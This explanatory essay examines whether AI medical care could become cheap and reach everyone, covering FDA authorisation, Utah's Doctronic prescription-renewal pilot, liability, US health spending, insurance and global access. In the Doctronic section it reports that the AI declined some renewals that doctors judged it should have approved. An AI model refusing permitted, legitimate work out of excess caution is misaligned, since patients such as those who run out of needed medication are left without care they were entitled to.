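Medical advice from AI could reach almost anyone with a phone, because each answer costs little. Treatment that needs drugs, blood or an operating theatre is much less likely to reach everyone unless governments or donors pay for it. Musk's third premise was that care from machines will be very cheap, and his fourth was that it will reach everyone. Even a machine as good as he expects would need permission to treat patients, and someone would have to pay for the care and deliver it.

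### What regulators allow

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same. Language models are generative AI, so none had FDA authorisation to diagnose or treat anyone.

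For 1,553 of those devices, the company only had to show that its product was as safe and effective as one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. That route would be hard to use for an AI doctor because no comparable device exists. A robot surgeon would probably fall into the highest-risk class, which requires clinical evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

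The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress has excluded some software from that definition, such as programs that promote a healthy lifestyle and some that advise doctors who can check the reasoning. The FDA doesn't currently review general chatbots either. Anyone can therefore ask ChatGPT about a rash, but it can't prescribe treatment.

UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes, comes closest to an exception. According to the law firm Steptoe, its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software in which patients talk to a language model. But the model only handles the conversation. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a system in which a doctor sets the treatment plan and fixed rules calculate each insulin dose. The summary doesn't mention language models or list any clinical studies.

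The FDA is also letting a few companies treat patients before it has authorised their products. Its TEMPO pilot covers devices for some chronic conditions, and the companies must report how patients fare. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). One participant, Limbic, offers talking therapy by telephone to people with depression or anxiety, and another helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. Both use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

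Limbic offers a small version of what Musk has in mind. Since late August 2026, older Americans on Medicare have been able to have twenty-minute therapy sessions with its AI voice, without a smartphone. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get through FDA review, describes a trial in which 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a plain language model or Limbic's system. Experts who didn't know which was which rated the technique in Limbic's sessions higher than the human therapists', but they didn't assess whether anyone recovered. Human clinicians supervise every patient, and the service excludes people who are suicidal or have dementia, among others.

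In August the FDA published a discussion paper on testing generative AI somewhat like the way medical schools test doctors, with benchmarks first and then checks in realistic conditions. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. That could get useful systems to patients years sooner, though some patients would encounter faults before anyone had found them. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), and has not yet issued guidance.

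Europe has gone slightly further. In 2025 a German product called Prof. Valmed received the certificate it needed for sale as a medical device in the European Union. It uses a language model to advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment, but does not treat patients itself.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets AI do a task that normally requires a doctor. A company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants and birth control. Patients pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew addictive drugs, and Doctronic left out injections as a precaution.

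Doctors check every renewal in the trial's first phase. They will check 10 per cent in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The trial was still in its first phase after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which also gives the results of the first five months.

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor to check agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the rest, at least one of the two had approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, leaving about two that neither approved. Of the 28 requests that the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine. Most of its disagreements with doctors therefore erred on the side of safety, although a patient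 who runs out of blood pressure tablets because of a needless refusal can also be harmed.

These are good early results for a routine task, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the checking. The trial didn't compare the AI with doctors renewing prescriptions as usual, who sometimes approve them without much thought. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state after about three months, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

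In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately and complaining that the board had learned of it only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the two sides have since set up a joint working group. If renewing an existing prescription causes this much argument, permission for a robot to operate alone will probably take longer than Musk expects, even if the robot is ready.

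### Who is liable when AI is wrong?

Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). This protects Doctronic from state discipline, which is different from protection against a lawsuit by an injured patient.

American courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so it is unclear how they will divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the developer. Organisations representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that developers are best able to evaluate their own products, though their members would also benefit from someone else being responsible.

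Who is liable for an AI system's mistakes affects the price of care. If doctors are liable, they will want to check all of the system's work, and someone has to pay for their time. If developers are liable, the system can work alone more easily, but developers may charge more to cover lawsuits, or refuse risky patients.

Under a directive that European Union member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its developer without proving that the developer was careless. The patient will still have to show that the system was defective and caused the harm.

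### What if doctors cost nothing?

The United States spent $5.28 trillion on health in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to *National health expenditures, 2024* (Hardiman, 2026), an American Medical Association analysis of the official accounts. Stanciuc gives a lower figure of $14,775 per person, from the research group Peterson-KFF. The lower figure seems to leave out investment in medical research, buildings and equipment, which almost exactly equals the $699 difference.

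The accounts give a rough idea of how much Musk's machines could save.

| Spending in 2024 | Total (billions) | Per person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | $1,634.7 | $4,792 | 31.0% |
| Physicians' services | $829.0 | $2,430 | 15.7% |
| Prescription drugs | $467.0 | $1,369 | 8.8% |
| Nursing homes and home care | $389.3 | $1,141 | 7.4% |
| Insurers' administration, taxes and profits | $306.0 | $897 | 5.8% |
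| Clinical services, such as outpatient centres | $280.7 | $823 | 5.3% |
| Everything else | $1,371.9 | $4,022 | 26.0% |

If AI replaced everything in the second row and cost nothing to run, the bill would fall by $2,430 per person to about $13,044. Spending grew by 7.2 per cent in 2024, and at that rate the bill would return to its old level in about two and a half years.

This underestimates how much robots could save, because labour also makes up about 56 per cent of hospitals' costs, according to the American Hospital Association. If free machines replaced all of that labour, as well as physicians' and clinical services, the total bill would fall by about 38 per cent, to roughly $9,500 per person. That is still far more than most people in the world earn in a year.

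The rest includes drugs, hospital buildings and medical equipment. The "everything else" row includes $86.4 billion for items such as hearing aids, glasses and oxygen, according to *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Musk could fairly reply that robots would make much of this cheaper too, since people build the hospitals and make the scanners. But many new drugs are expensive because a patent keeps competitors away, even when a pill costs pennies to make. A cure discovered by a superintelligence would not be cheap either if the owner charged whatever patients or insurers would pay.

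### Has AI lowered spending so far?

There is little sign that AI has reduced total health spending. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023), by Nikhil Sahni and colleagues, projects that hospitals, doctors and insurers could save 5 to 10 per cent of US health spending within five years if they used existing AI more widely. CMS reports that spending rose quickly in 2023 and 2024, mainly because people used more care, but figures from those years reveal little about the effect of AI in 2026.

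AI can also raise spending without changing anyone's treatment. American insurers usually pay more for a visit when the doctor's notes show a more complicated problem. An AI scribe that records everything the patient mentioned can therefore justify a larger bill. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported that after it adopted a scribe, the measure of work used to pay its doctors rose 11 per cent and serious diagnoses recorded per visit rose 14 per cent.

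Some of those bills may be fairer, because busy doctors often forget to record work they have done. But whoever pays for the visit still pays more. Medicare sorts routine visits into five levels of complexity and pays roughly 40 per cent more for level four than for level three. If a scribe moved one in ten level-three visits up to level four, Medicare would pay about 4 per cent more for the same care. Insurers can use AI to challenge these bills, so both sides may spend money on AI to argue over them.

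If AI makes appointments cheaper and people who used to go without start having them, total spending on healthcare could rise while everyone is better off. For Musk's claim to hold, the price of each treatment has to fall, but total spending doesn't. Even a machine that costs a few cents to run won't lower the price a patient pays unless competition or a government forces the seller to pass on the saving.

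### Losing a job and losing insurance

The reporter who objected that people without jobs wouldn't get this care had a good point about the United States, where a little over half of people have health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. Private employers paid 72 per cent of the cost of their workers' insurance in 2024, according to CMS, and households paid the rest.

Someone who loses a job at a company with 20 or more employees can usually keep the insurance for 18 months, but has to pay the employer's share too. According to KFF, the average employer family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, and workers paid about $6,850 of that. Keeping such a plan would therefore cost about $20,000 more a year, which few people can afford just after losing their salary.

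They can instead buy a plan on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, but many of these plans became more expensive when extra subsidies expired at the end of 2025. Stanciuc cites a KFF report that marketplace plans had since lost 3 million members. Some of those people will have found other insurance. Hardiman notes that the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that ending the subsidies would add 2.2 million people to the uninsured in 2026. Even before the subsidies ended, 26.7 million Americans, about 8 per cent of the population, had no insurance at any time in 2025, according to Census Bureau figures that Stanciuc cites.

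Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes, covers many people who lose their jobs. But from January 2027, a law passed in 2025 will require many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, with exceptions for illness and for parents of young children. Someone replaced by a robot could lose their employer's insurance and then struggle to qualify for Medicaid. Hardiman cites an estimate that the law will reduce Medicaid's membership in 2034 by 7.6 million.

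The objection is much weaker in Britain or Canada, where people keep their public health cover when they lose their jobs. Congress could provide the same protection. But mass unemployment would strain public systems too, because governments pay for them partly by taxing wages. In the United States, private businesses also paid $967 billion towards health care in 2024, much of it for their workers' insurance. If machines did most of the work, that money would have to come from another source.

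Musk could also answer that cheap care makes insurance less important. Nobody needs insurance to pay Doctronic's $4 fee. That holds for advice and routine prescriptions, but not for a premature baby who needs weeks in intensive care.

### Could a universal high income pay for it?

Musk's best reply to the reporter would be his prediction of a universal high income. Hilotin reports that Musk was already predicting this in 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and has since suggested that money may become less important.

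Whether a country could afford this depends almost entirely on economic growth. Paying every American $50,000 a year would cost about $17 trillion, or 58 per cent of US GDP in 2024. If the economy grew tenfold, as Musk predicts, the same payment would take less than 6 per cent of GDP. People would still need insurance, because treating a serious illness can cost several times $50,000 in a year, but they could afford to buy it.

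Someone would also have to distribute the money. The income from robots goes first to the people who own them, and most people own no shares in Tesla. A government could tax the owners or buy shares on behalf of its citizens. If Musk is right that output will grow faster than the money supply, the government could perhaps even create the money without causing inflation. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, so such payments can last for decades. But the dividend was only $1,000 in 2025, partly because politicians had other uses for the money.

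Sharing the income between countries would be harder. The American government can tax Tesla and send cheques to Americans, but a farm worker in Malawi has no vote in American elections and no claim on that tax. Spending as much on healthcare for everyone in the world as America spends per person would cost about $125 trillion a year, more than the world economy produced in 2024. American prices are unusually high, so good care could cost much less, but poor countries would still need a great deal of growth or help.

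Rich countries have become less willing to give that help. Musk led the Trump administration's drive to cut spending in early 2025, when the administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which paid for much of the HIV and malaria care in poor countries. He boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". He considered the agency corrupt, and he may believe that robots will make such aid unnecessary. Until they do, keeping his promise to everyone will require the kind of spending he helped to cut.

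### What a phone can't supply

About 4.6 billion people, more than half the world, lacked full access to essential health services in 2023, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank in *Tracking Universal Health Coverage* (2025). Most of them get some care. A woman may, for example, have had her children vaccinated but have nowhere to get treated for high blood pressure. The same report estimates that 2.1 billion people face financial hardship because of what they pay for care.

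AI on a phone could help many of them, but how much it helps depends on what is wrong.

| Problem | What a phone can supply | What else the patient may need |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Talking therapy and regular check-ins | Drugs, or a person to step in during a crisis |
| Pneumonia in a child | Recognising danger signs and choosing a drug | Antibiotics, and oxygen in severe cases |
| Type 2 diabetes | Advice on diet and insulin doses | Insulin, test strips and somewhere cool to keep the insulin |
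| Heavy bleeding after birth | Step-by-step instructions for a midwife | Drugs, fluids, blood and sometimes surgery |

The items in the last column are often missing. The WHO has estimated that about half of the people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin don't get it, so even a perfect version of UpDoc wouldn't help them. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 15 per cent of health facilities have no electricity, and only about half of hospitals have a reliable supply, according to *Energizing Health* (2023), by the WHO, the World Bank and two energy organisations. Without backup power, a hospital can't run an oxygen machine or a robot surgeon during a power cut. In 2015, the *Lancet* Commission on Global Surgery found that about 5 billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery.

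Better decisions can still save many lives where the basic supplies exist. In the 2023 E-MOTIVE trial, about 80 hospitals in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania tried to reduce severe bleeding after birth. Half of them gave midwives a plastic sheet that measured blood loss and a set of treatments to start as soon as the loss was too great. Severe bleeding, surgery for bleeding or death from bleeding affected 1.6 per cent of women in those hospitals and 4.3 per cent in the others. The trial used no AI, and the women needed drugs as well as better decisions. But a good AI system could help with those decisions by detecting a problem early and recommending what to do next.

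### Phones, drones and cheap drugs

The best reason to expect this care to spread is that software is cheap to copy. Training another doctor takes years, but a company can give another million people access to the same AI system as soon as it has enough computing power. Even if a far better model were a hundred times as expensive to run as the one in the Nairobi clinics, it would cost about $4 per patient, the price of a prescription renewal in Utah.

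Many of the patients already have the device they would need, a mobile phone. In 2000 there were about 12 mobile phone subscriptions for every 100 people worldwide, and now there are more subscriptions than people. About four in five people aged ten or over own a mobile phone, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Phones spread so quickly partly because companies could make money selling cheap handsets and small amounts of prepaid credit to poor people, without waiting for a government to lay a cable to every village.

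But the people who most need a doctor are the least likely to be online. The same agency estimates that only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025. A voice service like Limbic's, which works on an ordinary telephone, could reach many of those who are offline.

Machines can also carry supplies. Drones have delivered blood to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016. A 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health* found that the drones arrived faster than road vehicles would have, and that hospitals threw away much less expired blood. This gives some support to Musk's belief that robots will solve physical problems as well as intellectual ones. But the Rwandan government paid for the service, and people still had to donate the blood.

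HIV treatment is probably the best example of expensive care reaching very poor people. In 2000 a year's supply of the drugs cost more than $10,000, and almost nobody in Africa could get them. Indian companies then made cheap copies, which brought the price below $50, and foreign donors and African governments paid for most of the drugs and clinics. By 2024 about 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were on treatment, according to UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme. A villager with HIV in 2024 could get better treatment than any billionaire could buy in 1990, though about 9 million people still had none.
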